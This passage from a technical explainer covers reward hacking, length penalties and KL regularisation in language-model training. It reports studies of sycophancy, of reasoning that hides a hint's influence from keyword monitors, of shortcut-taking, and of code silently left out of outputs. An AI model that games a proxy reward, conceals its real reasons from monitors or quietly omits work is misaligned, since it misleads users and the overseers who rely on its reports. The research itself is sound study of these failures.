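The rise in confidence is also small compared with the fall in accuracy. A simpler explanation is that the model used some of the extra tokens to work out or qualify its answers, and did worse without them. If so, the result is mainly overcorrection, with a modest change in tone. Under either explanation, the measured length bias could shrink while the answers got worse.

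### Sycophancy and length

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for a link between length and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only those where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Across 14,375 responses from eight language models, those that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. When the researchers separately asked the models for only a verdict, they found no reliable link between the verdict and length.

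If the same link holds in a base model, the covariance rule predicts that a length penalty will make the model more sycophantic. In the training experiment, sycophancy did not increase significantly. The link may be weaker in Llama-3.2-3B than in the eight models, or the two tests may measure different behaviour, since endorsing someone's conduct differs from abandoning a correct answer under pressure. A correlation between two features is a reason to track both during training, but it doesn't establish that penalising one will noticeably shift the other.

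### Retests of published corrections

The same researchers retested two published methods with five reward models, each of which chose the best of several answers to a prompt. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), Huang and colleagues fit a smooth curve of score against length and subtract it from the score. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein and colleagues find the direction in a reward model's internal features that corresponds to a bias and remove its contribution. Three people worked on both the second paper and the retest, so the researchers were partly checking their own method.

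On AlpacaEval prompts, the calibration cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after calibration, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original one. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five reward models tended to score longer answers higher after calibration, and for the four strongest this bias was larger than before.

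As in training, only the correlation within a prompt matters here, so the pooled figure was the wrong one to reduce. The effect on quality was mixed, with the length-controlled win rate falling in two cases and rising in two others, and GSM8K accuracy falling by 3.6 points in one case. Two of the declines were larger than the margin of error. These tests didn't measure other features, so the failures could come from overcorrecting for length or from exploiting another feature instead.

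Fein and colleagues' method did better, improving the measure of true reward for four of the five reward models. The retests therefore support a narrower conclusion than the theorem might suggest. Corrections often help, but a good result on pooled audit answers doesn't show which corrections will.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although two of those results come from the researchers' own retests. Another 12 tested trained or selected answers and found an improvement, but didn't report how a stated list of other features changed. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in true reward under optimisation. None of the 30 measured the trained model's confidence.

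So none of these works reports enough to establish a clean success by the paper's standard. That standard is demanding, and a work could have corrected the bias without meeting it. Some of the 12 works that found improvements may well be clean successes.

### What a better test can and can't certify

The practical advice is to use a corrected reward model in a short training run, or have it pick the best of several answers, and then examine the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two base models of different origins and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, alongside an independent measure of correctness.

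Even a thorough test of this kind can rule out substitution only among the features it measures. A policy might start to use more headings, flatter the user in a new way or cite more sources, and nobody would notice unless they measured it. The classification also uses averages, so it would miss a change in which half of the answers became more confident and the other half became less confident by the same amount.

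Tracking more features also produces more false alarms. Averages in real data always shift a little, so developers have to decide which changes are larger than chance. If a correction has no effect on ten unrelated features and each test has a 5% error rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one feature appears to have shifted. Lamparth and colleagues accept such false alarms to miss fewer real cases. A developer who acted on every false alarm would keep correcting biases that training never introduced.

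Similar failures were known before the paper named them. In image recognition, *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023) found that suppressing one shortcut can make a classifier rely more on another. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a theory of attributes that a reward leaves out altogether. Lamparth and colleagues group it with studies in which continuing to optimise a fixed reward eventually lowers the true reward. The theory's remedy is to replace that reward with one that draws on everything the designers value. In the Llama experiment, the reward had no separate term for factual accuracy, and accuracy fell. The corresponding remedy would be to add a reward for accuracy, which is possible only where somebody can check the answers.

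### Length penalties when correctness can be checked

Maths problems allow such a check, and length penalties have a better record there. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, gave wrong answers a reward of 0 and correct ones a reward of

1 − α × logistic((length − mean length) / standard deviation),

where the mean and standard deviation come from the correct answers to the same problem. The logistic function keeps the penalty between 0 and α. With α below 1, even a very long correct answer earns more than a wrong one. Comparing lengths within each problem also avoids punishing the long solutions that hard problems need.

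Two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, were trained on 3,200 problems for 100 steps. With α = 0.1, the larger model's solutions on the MATH benchmark shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. With α = 0.2, solutions to AIME competition problems shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2%.

Only part of this saving came from the penalty, because training with α = 0 also shortened solutions on both benchmarks. Compared with that run, α = 0.2 used 22% fewer tokens on AIME and 77% fewer on GSM8K, so the model cut more on the easier problems. The strongest penalty, α = 0.4, shortened solutions quickly and caused a larger drop in performance.

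Arora and Zanette left out a step of ordinary GRPO, dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, and this turned out to be critical. When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division cancels α, which sets the strength of the penalty. If the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest answer gets an advantage of √3, or about 1.73, whether α is 0.05 or 0.4. In a test run with the division, length and accuracy both fell rapidly. A developer using ordinary GRPO could therefore choose a very small α and still penalise length severely.

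### Does shorter reasoning hide more?

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so people can read how it reached its conclusion. A length penalty might teach the model to leave out the revealing parts. In early 2026, two researchers tested this in a two-week project, using the same form of reward. They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 2,400 of the same maths problems, and also examined the models that Arora and Zanette had trained.

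The main test used multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The model answered each question twice, once as written and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. When the model switched to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its reasoning admitted the hint's influence. The model's faithfulness rate is the share of switches where it did.

Faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty and the number of training steps. Across models and stages of training, the increase roughly tracked how much the penalty had shortened solutions to separate maths problems. The later researchers say this is the opposite of what Arora and Zanette reported. The two studies differ mainly in how they score the reasoning.

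The earlier test searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention of the hint counted as faithful. The later test used a language model to judge whether the reasoning presented the hint as a basis for the answer. Suppose the model writes that the professor favours option B and that it must think independently, then picks B anyway. The keyword search would count this reasoning as faithful, but the judge would not.

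Both trends can therefore occur in the same model. Suppose 100 answers switched to the hinted option. Before training, 60 mention the hint and 20 of those admit relying on it. After training, 50 mention it and 30 admit relying on it. Faithfulness falls from 60% to 50% if it is measured by mentions of the hint, but rises from 20% to 30% if it is measured by admissions of relying on it.

The researchers checked this explanation on the models of Arora and Zanette. With the keyword search, they reproduced the earlier figures within the margin of error for all but one model. Under the stricter test, faithfulness rose as the penalty increased on the same models. Moving the hint within the prompt changed the rates considerably, and the researchers had to try several positions to match the earlier figures. The direction of a trend under one fixed procedure is therefore more informative than any single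 rate.

The stricter test measures honesty better, because reasoning that denies the hint's influence doesn't pass it. A bare mention can still help someone monitoring the model, since it shows that the hint was present and might have mattered. If penalised models mention hints less often, a monitor that searches for keywords could miss more cases even as the reasoning becomes more candid.

Shorter answers explained only part of the rise in faithfulness. The researchers took the untrained model's faithfulness at each length and calculated what the overall rate would be if training had changed only the mix of lengths. For the most heavily penalised version of Qwen3-4B, this left about 59% of the increase unexplained. They tried to trace the rest to the model's internal activity and to how often it went back over its reasoning, but the results were unclear.

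In a follow-up test, the models were shown their earlier reasoning and asked whether the hint had influenced the answer. The question was put in both positive and negative forms to cancel out any tendency to say yes. Penalised models reported the influence more often, even when judging reasoning written by the untrained model. This makes it less likely that the main result came only from the choice of judge, though both tests rely on the same kind of hint.

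### Shortcuts and other side effects

The penalty also made Qwen3-4B more likely to take shortcuts. In one task, the model had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained only one. The untrained model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with α = 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of the failures, it had checked paragraph by paragraph and reported no errors. When instructed to work step by step, the trained model went back to checking word by word.

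With 100 attempts per model, a difference of 10 points is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The researchers also chose this task because they expected shortcuts, so the result shows that the problem can occur but doesn't estimate how common it is.

Another task was to reorganise a piece of code and return all of it. The most heavily penalised model often stopped after making the requested change, leaving out later parts of the code that didn't need editing. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part needed editing, the model included it and its success rate recovered. They regard the omissions as mild laziness, since the model still did the essential work, but a user who replaced the old file with the model's output would lose working code. A language model that read the reasoning couldn't predict the omissions, because the reasoning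 didn't mention them.

The researchers found no severe harm. On about 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, three penalised models refused bluntly more often and with an explanation less often, while the overall rate of compliance changed little. In 100 ordinary conversations, a judge saw almost no difference in false claims, confusion, tone or the amount of information given. A sample of 100 would reveal a large deterioration but could miss a moderate one. All the models were small, and the shortest reasoning was still about 15% of its original length.

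### Why the two experiments differ

The Llama and maths experiments differ in several ways, so their results don't contradict each other. In the Llama runs, the penalty applied to every answer and only a learned score protected quality, so a short wrong answer could earn a higher combined reward than a longer correct one. In the maths runs, the penalty applied only to correct answers, and a program checked correctness. Training could still favour some risky shortcuts, but it couldn't reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

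The models also differed in how much text they could spare. Reasoning models often check the same result several times, so they can drop thousands of tokens without losing anything important. Llama's answers averaged only about 200 tokens, so a cut is more likely to remove something useful.

The two experiments also measured different side effects. The maths project didn't track stated confidence or accuracy on open factual questions, the measures that deteriorated in Llama, and Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether written reasoning became more honest. A direct comparison would train one model under each kind of reward and apply both sets of tests. Until someone does that, the maths results are encouraging evidence for penalties tied to a reliable check, but they provide little evidence about penalties added to a preference score.

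## What does staying near the base model guarantee?

The KL penalty limits how much the policy changes, but it does not ensure that the change is for the better, so a developer cannot rely on it to contain the damage from a badly chosen length penalty.

The base model's KL penalty is zero, and the optimal policy scores at least as high as the base model on the full objective. The optimal policy's average combined reward must therefore exceed the base model's by at least β times the KL divergence between them. This guarantee applies only to the combined reward, not to the preference score or the length term separately.

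The second guarantee does cover the true reward. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any bounded quantity changes by at most its range times √(KL/2). The true reward in the invented example ranges from 0 to 1.2, so at a divergence of 0.42 nats (the unit of KL when it uses natural logarithms), its average can rise or fall by at most 0.55. Once the divergence reaches 2 nats, the limit equals the whole range and no longer restricts the change.

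### Equal distances, opposite results

The table shows the optimal policies for several settings in the example.

| Setting | KL from base model | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.71 |
| λ = 0, β = 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| λ = 0, β = 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| λ = 1, β = 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| λ = 1, β = 1 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| λ = 1, β = 2 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| λ = 1, β = 10 | 0.003 | 0.69 |

At a distance of 0.42 nats from the base model, one policy is better than the base model and another is much worse. The policy at λ = 0 and β = 0.5 is further away than either and is still better than the base model.

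KL divergence depends only on how much the probabilities change. The base model already gives the worst answer, the short wrong answer D, 30% of the time, so raising its share to 71% multiplies its probability by only 2.4. With no length penalty, the padded answer C grows from 10% to 43%, a factor of 4.3.

Raising β reduces the damage at λ = 1, but every policy in those rows is still worse than the base model. By the covariance rule, a larger β shrinks the change in true reward without altering its sign. For small moves away from the base model, that change is negative once λ exceeds about 0.56.

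### A guarantee for correlated rewards

A useful guarantee therefore needs an assumption about the reward as well as a limit on distance from the base model. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reward as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the base model's behaviour. The paper defines reward hacking as a policy optimised for the proxy earning less true reward than the base model.

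This definition is narrower than Skalse and colleagues' definition, under which almost every pair of rewards is hackable. It also sets a threshold for the true reward. In the example, the preference score is a proxy with r = 0.59. It is hackable because maximising it without a KL penalty leads to always giving C, which earns a true reward of 0.5. At β = 0.5, however, training on it isn't reward hacking, since the true reward ends at 0.85.

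The guarantee uses a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = average of (policy probability / base probability) − 1,

with the average taken over the policy's own answers. Write σ for a reward's standard deviation over the base model's answers, and "gain" for the change in its average from the base model to the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

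The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base model. It then splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r². Moving to another policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ² times the remainder's standard deviation under the base model. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

The bound holds for any policy that gives only answers the base model could also give, however the developer trained it. A developer who has estimated r and σ_true on the base model's answers can calculate the bound without measuring the trained policy's true reward. The paper's definition pools behaviour across situations, but the same proof works for each prompt separately. That suits preference scores, which have an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

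Here are the results for the example at β = 0.5:

| λ | r | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 1.63 | at least +0.10 | +0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.07 | at least +0.01 | +0.05 |
| 1 | −0.43 | 0.84 | no lower bound | −0.40 |

In the first row, the guaranteed improvement is close to the actual improvement. If the developer lowers β to 0.25 at λ = 0, χ² rises to 4.27 and the bound allows a loss of up to 0.16. The actual loss is 0.01, which is just enough to count as reward hacking.

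At λ = 1, the combined reward's correlation r with the true reward is negative, so it isn't a proxy. Dividing by a negative r reverses the inequality, and the same proof then gives an upper bound on the true reward. By this bound, the true reward must fall by at least 0.025 at β = 2, and it actually falls by 0.10. A reward model can be a good proxy and stop being one when the developer subtracts a length penalty. Developers therefore need to measure the correlation for the combined reward that training will use.

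Even with a positive correlation, the bound may not guarantee an improvement for any policy. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where no policy has a positive bound, even though some policy would raise both rewards. Training to maximise the bound still prevents reward hacking in these cases, because the base model itself has a bound of zero.

### Why chi-squared instead of KL?

Chi-squared (χ²) divergence penalizes making a very rare answer common far more than KL divergence does. If the base model gives an answer once in a million times and the policy gives it 1% of the time, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, while χ² is about 100. The gap arises because KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² grows with the ratio itself. The difference matters because a reward model is most likely to be wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on.

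The same property makes the guarantee hard to use once a policy has moved far from the base model. χ² is always at least exp(KL) − 1, so a policy 10 nats away has a χ² of at least 22,000. At r = 0.59, the proxy gain would then have to exceed 120 standard deviations for the bound to be positive. A policy that differs from its base model by 0.05 nats per token reaches 10 nats in 200 tokens. For long answers, the theorem is therefore more useful for choosing between penalties than for certifying a finished model.

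KL may be a reasonable choice if β is right. In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) analyse systems that sample several answers from a fixed base model and select one using an imperfect reward model. They start from a known lower bound on the worst-case loss relative to a chosen target policy. This bound grows with the reward model's error on the base model's answers and with the target's χ² divergence from the base model.

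They prove that selection with a KL penalty can match this bound up to a constant factor, given enough samples and normally distributed errors. The best penalty strength is the typical reward error divided by the square root of a coverage coefficient. This coefficient is larger for targets further from the base model. With a weaker penalty, selection exploits more of the reward model's errors, and with a stronger one, it misses useful information in the scores. In practice, developers don't know the coverage coefficient, so they can't calculate the best penalty strength.

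### Experiments with the two penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a language model and in four simulated environments. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters. Its proxy reward came from a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. Each figure is the median true reward over five random seeds, at the best penalty strength.

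| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base model | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty | 16.94 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. The 0.13-point difference between them is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, so it is weak evidence for χ² by itself.

Reliability is a better argument for the χ² penalty. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models with the base model, the five χ² runs won between 52% and 54% of the time. The five KL runs ranged from 12% to 54%, because one had hacked the reward. The median true reward was above the base model's at five of the nine penalty strengths tested with χ², and at two of the nine tested with KL. The χ² penalty worked over a hundredfold range of strengths, so a developer would be less likely to miss a good setting.

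In these comparisons, the researchers used the true reward to choose each method's best strength, an advantage that real training lacks. The larger reward model is also only a substitute for quality. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it directly because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

In the other environments, actions have consequences over many steps. In one, a controller gives insulin to a simulated patient, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its individual actions, but over time the patient's glucose can move far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also penalised differences in the occupancy measure, the distribution of situations and actions that a policy encounters.

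| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 |
| Insulin control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Penalising actions prevented the worst outcomes but did not clearly improve on the base policy in the pandemic and insulin tasks. The researchers also prove that almost every penalty based only on action distributions fails to guarantee an improvement in general.

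When a language model gives a single answer to a prompt, the KL divergence of the actions equals the KL divergence of the occupancy measure, because each sequence of tokens leads to a unique text. The two can differ once a model uses tools or talks with a user over several turns, because the environment affects what happens next. A small change in how an agent acts could then have large effects despite a small KL penalty.

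### When the comparisons don't cover the base model's answers

The bound assumes that the proxy agrees with the true reward on the base model's answers. Developers often train the proxy on comparisons of answers from other models, which leaves it barely tested on some of the base model's answers. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) show in *Sail into the Headwind* that this can cause reward hacking even when the trained model stays very close to the base model.

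The proof uses three possible answers and policies in which no answer can be more than about 2.7 times as likely as another. The dataset covers a good answer well but contains only one comparison involving a bad one. Judges' choices are partly random, so the bad answer sometimes wins that comparison. When it does, training raises the bad answer's probability as though the result were reliable.

When true rewards lie between 0 and 1, there is at least about a 10% chance that the trained policy falls short of the best available policy by more than 0.15. This holds even for very large datasets, provided that only one comparison includes the bad answer. The result covers several methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, including one that uses a χ² penalty.

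Rashidinejad and Tian prove a similar result for a base model that is already the best policy in its class. If a rarely tested good answer loses its comparison by chance, training makes the model less likely to give that answer and lowers the true reward by more than 0.1. This again happens with probability at least about 10%. These are constructed cases, so they don't establish how often real training fails this way, but they show why a developer should check the proxy on answers from the base model.

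### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty of any strength can fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as t grows. The normal distribution has light tails, so the probability of extreme values quickly becomes negligible.

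The paper illustrates the problem using Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, where the chance of an error above a large t is about 1.1/t³. Suppose a policy matches the base model, except that it raises the share of answers with errors above t to 1/t^0.8. The last column gives the smallest divergence that could produce the same average error if errors were normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

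| t | Share of answers with errors above t | Average error | KL | KL needed with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | 3.8 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.063% | 9.5 | 0.012 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 | 94 |

As t grows, the average error rises while the divergence falls towards zero. At β = 10, the penalty is 2.3 points in the first row and about 0.005 in the last. Increasing β can't solve the problem, because for any β, some policy has a t high enough to make the penalty negligible.

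In the last row, more than 99.99% of the answers are ordinary ones from the base model. If the true reward has light tails, its average must therefore stay close to the base model's. The policy earns an enormous proxy reward but is no better than the base model, though not necessarily worse. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

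Real reward models have so far not shown such tails, although the evidence is limited. The researchers scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, and Starling's were ambiguous. Starling's scores were also approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, which are closer to what a policy would produce.

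They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model. The search covered only two reward models and a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavy tails elsewhere.

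The linear length penalty can't create this problem by itself, because the reward for brevity can't exceed its value at zero tokens. Developers can also prevent the problem by limiting the size of the preference score. Kwa and colleagues warn that such a limit can distort the goal when extreme outcomes matter, as they do for a share-trading agent that may face huge losses.

### Light tails are not enough

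When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, optimisation works as intended. The factor exp(R/β) in the optimal policy splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error. Because the error is independent of the true reward, its factor doesn't change the true reward's distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with such errors, the average true reward grows without bound as β approaches zero if the true reward has no upper limit.

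Real errors often depend on the answer's quality. In the invented example, the preference score exceeds the true reward by 2.0 points for C, which is worse than average, and by at most 0.8 for the other answers. Weakening the KL penalty eventually favours C, even though all the errors are bounded. Kwa and colleagues describe a continuous version in which only middling answers have errors. Selecting for very high scores then picks middling answers with large errors, although the errors average zero at every level of quality.

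This dependence is their preferred explanation for earlier experiments in which optimising against a reward model first improved the policy and then made it worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the term overoptimisation for this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements to measure it precisely would have been expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train proxy reward models, then scored the policies optimised against those proxies.

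For reinforcement learning, they found that the gain in gold reward followed

gain = d × (a − b × log d), where d = √KL.

The constants a and b depend on factors such as the proxy's size and its training data. The gain rises at first, then falls. Under this formula, it returns to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, whatever the values of a and b.

The running example has a similar peak when λ = 0, although it doesn't follow this formula:

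| β | KL | Preference score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 1.57 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 2.11 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 1.34 | 2.35 | 0.70 |

Finding the peak requires measuring the true reward, as does finding the proxy points of Moskovitz and colleagues. The peak also moves when the reward changes. At λ = 1, the true reward falls from the start, so the best distance from the base model is zero.

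Later work has found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to policies trained directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

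The effect of collecting more comparisons is also unsettled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original experiments varied the size of the dataset but didn't identify an explicit law for its effect. Developers can't yet use these results to calculate how far a policy can safely move from the base model for a given number of comparisons.

### How the KL penalty depends on length

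The KL penalty can affect how long answers are. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that training usually applies the preference score once, at the end of an answer, but applies the KL penalty at each token. The penalty at each token is β times the difference between the token's log-probability under the policy and under the base model. The penalty for the whole answer is the sum of these token penalties.

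Suppose training gives the policy a new writing style that diverges from the base model by 0.01 nats per token. The total divergence is then 1.5 nats for a 150-token answer and 5 nats for a 500-token answer. At β = 0.5, the longer answer's penalty is 1.75 points larger, the same difference as under a length penalty of λ = 0.5. In general, a constant divergence of k nats per token has the same effect as increasing λ by 100 × β × k.

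At the exact optimum, two answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds from the base model, even if one is ten times longer, so this hidden length penalty is absent. It arises in practice because a real network shares parameters across tokens and contexts, so a change that improves one part of an answer can also alter every later token. The strength of the penalty can also change during training as the divergence per token grows, even though β stays the same.

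*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) describes the same effect with a teacher model as the anchor. Summing the penalty over tokens makes its effective strength β times the length of the answer, which can favour short outputs. The paper averages the penalty over tokens instead, so its strength no longer depends on length.

Averaging the KL penalty over tokens is a problem when the reward model favours padding. A deviation of 1 nat in a 500-token answer is penalised a tenth as much as the same deviation in a 50-token answer, so the policy can move further towards long answers that the reward model overrates. Neither averaging nor summing is neutral in every sense, and a value of β chosen for one can't be used unchanged for the other.

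Measurements during training are consistent with the KL penalty restraining length. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports answers close to the maximum allowed length under ordinary PPO and shorter ones with a KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues found that removing the penalty lengthened answers. Part of this effect may come from the penalty limiting how much the policy exploits the reward model's length bias, and these comparisons don't separate that from the effect of the penalty accumulating over tokens.

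However, a tight KL limit doesn't remove the incentive to write more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that models relied more on simple features such as length when they were smaller or had a smaller KL budget. Correcting for length changed the quality models achieved at a given distance from the base model, but it didn't stop overoptimisation and may have worsened it. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that the best β depends strongly on how reliable the comparisons are, so a setting that worked on one dataset may fail on another.

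Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, argue that penalties on individual tokens restrict useful changes too much. They instead penalise answers whose internal features, in a specially trained reward model, are far from the base model's usual range. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that had exploited the reward were clear outliers. With this penalty, a policy could change its wording freely as long as its answers remained typical in these features. But the penalty would probably not stop the failure at λ = 1, because the short wrong answer D is already typical of the base model.

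## Is the base model a safe default?

The base model is a safe default only to the extent that its own behaviour is acceptable. Even then, a KL limit can let training turn something the base model almost never does into something the policy does often. "Default" can also mean more than one thing:

- a point that is costly to leave, as under the KL penalty
- a floor, so that no component may fall below the base model's level
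- a disagreement point, the outcome if the objectives can't be reconciled
- the behaviour that training keeps wherever the rewards disagree, as under the zero-step rule.

A policy can be acceptable under one of these readings and not under another. With the KL penalty, a component can fall if another gains enough, while with a floor, the policy can move any distance from the base model as long as no component falls. The zero-step rule would keep even the short wrong answer D at its base probability of 30%.

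### A floor under each component

Write Jᵢ(π) for the average of component i under policy π, with the sign chosen so that higher is better. The floor requires

Jᵢ(π) ≥ Jᵢ(base model) for every component i.

This rule suits preference scores better than a fixed minimum does because it compares two policies on the same prompts, which cancels any constant added to the scores.

In the invented example, a policy passes if its average score is at least 1.33 and its average length is at most 200 tokens. The optimum at λ = 0.5 passes, with a score of 1.36 and a length of 198 tokens. The optimum at λ = 1, where the penalty is harmful, fails because its score is 0.80. The optimum at λ = 0 has the highest true reward of the three, 0.85, but fails because it averages 369 tokens. With β = 0.5, the optimum passes only when λ is between about 0.49 and 0.52.

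The developer gives up less by applying the floor only to the preference score. If longer answers are acceptable, the developer could set a separate length limit of 400 tokens, which the policy at λ = 0 would meet.

The floor protects the true reward only loosely. A policy that gives D 53% of the time, the thorough answer B 31% and the padded answer C 16% meets both conditions, yet its true reward is 0.45, well below the base model's 0.71. A policy that gives the concise answer A two-thirds of the time and B one-third also meets them, and its true reward is 1.07. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking would distinguish these two policies, but it depends on the true reward, which a developer can't determine from the components.

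Small gains are also hard to verify. The base model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.68, so with 1,000 answers from each policy, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of about 0.03. The policy at λ = 0.5 exceeds the floor by 0.03, too little for a test of that size to confirm.

### The Nash product

Nash bargaining is a rule from game theory for choosing among outcomes that improve on a disagreement point. With two components and disagreement levels d₁ and d₂, it maximises

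(J₁(π) − d₁) × (J₂(π) − d₂)

over the policies for which both gains are positive. The product is close to zero if either gain is, so the rule favours policies that improve both. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), designers must specify this fallback and usually leave it implicit.

With the base model as the disagreement point and no KL penalty, the Nash solution in the invented example gives B 56% of the time and D 44%. The score rises by about 0.05 and answers get about 10 tokens shorter. MGDA ended at a similar mixture, but its endpoint depended on the unit of length. The Nash solution doesn't depend on the unit, because changing it multiplies every product of the two gains by the same factor. But A disappears from the mixture and the true reward falls to 0.67, because the rule balances gains in score and length without taking the true reward into account.

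The choice of disagreement point can decide the result. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equal groups of people and three options. The first group values the options at 1, ½ and 0, and the second at 0, ½ and 1. If the disagreement point is zero for both groups, the product of their gains is ¼ for the middle option and 0 for the others, so the compromise wins. Suppose instead that the base model always gives the first group's favourite. Any change would leave that group worse off, so a floor at the base model would rule out the compromise and protect whichever group the model already favours.

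Zhong and colleagues study how to learn each group's rewards from comparisons and combine them, and they prove bounds on how far the resulting policy can fall short. A disagreement point has a clear meaning for groups of people because they can end up worse off than before. Score and length aren't parties to a negotiation, so the base model is a sensible disagreement point for them only if the developer would release it if training failed.

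### Few language-model methods use these rules

Few language-model papers use a floor or a Nash product with the base model as the reference. The closest method is probably MOPO (*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, 2025), which maximises how often the policy's answers win comparisons on a primary objective, minus a KL penalty, subject to lower bounds on the other objectives. If the opponent were the base model, a bound of one half would be exactly a floor at the base model, because the base model wins half of its comparisons against itself. MOPO instead treats the bounds as adjustable thresholds. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that 1.3-billion-parameter models trained this way did better than rival methods on every objective.

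Bargaining methods often measure gains from a point other than the base model. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026), which covers multi-objective learning in general, first finds an equilibrium between competing objectives and measures each gain from there. Nash-MTL, an older multi-task training method, applies the Nash product to each update and measures gains from the current model.

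*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compares nine ways to combine rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity on maths problems, including the bargaining rule Nash-MTL. When training started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nash-MTL and almost all the other methods made answers shorter and clearer, but accuracy fell from its peak. When it started from Qwen3-1.7B, Nash-MTL improved all three, so the starting model made more difference here than the bargaining rule.

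They also propose COVER, which raises a component's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal drops below a target. This sets a floor on the component's direction of change rather than its level. Accuracy on one benchmark fell from a peak of about 51% to 36% with a plain weighted sum, and from about 54% to 44% with COVER, a smaller but still large decline. A floor at the base model would have allowed either decline if the base model's accuracy was below the final figure, because such a floor prevents losses relative to the starting point but doesn't preserve gains made during training.

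### Quantilizers and the case for the default

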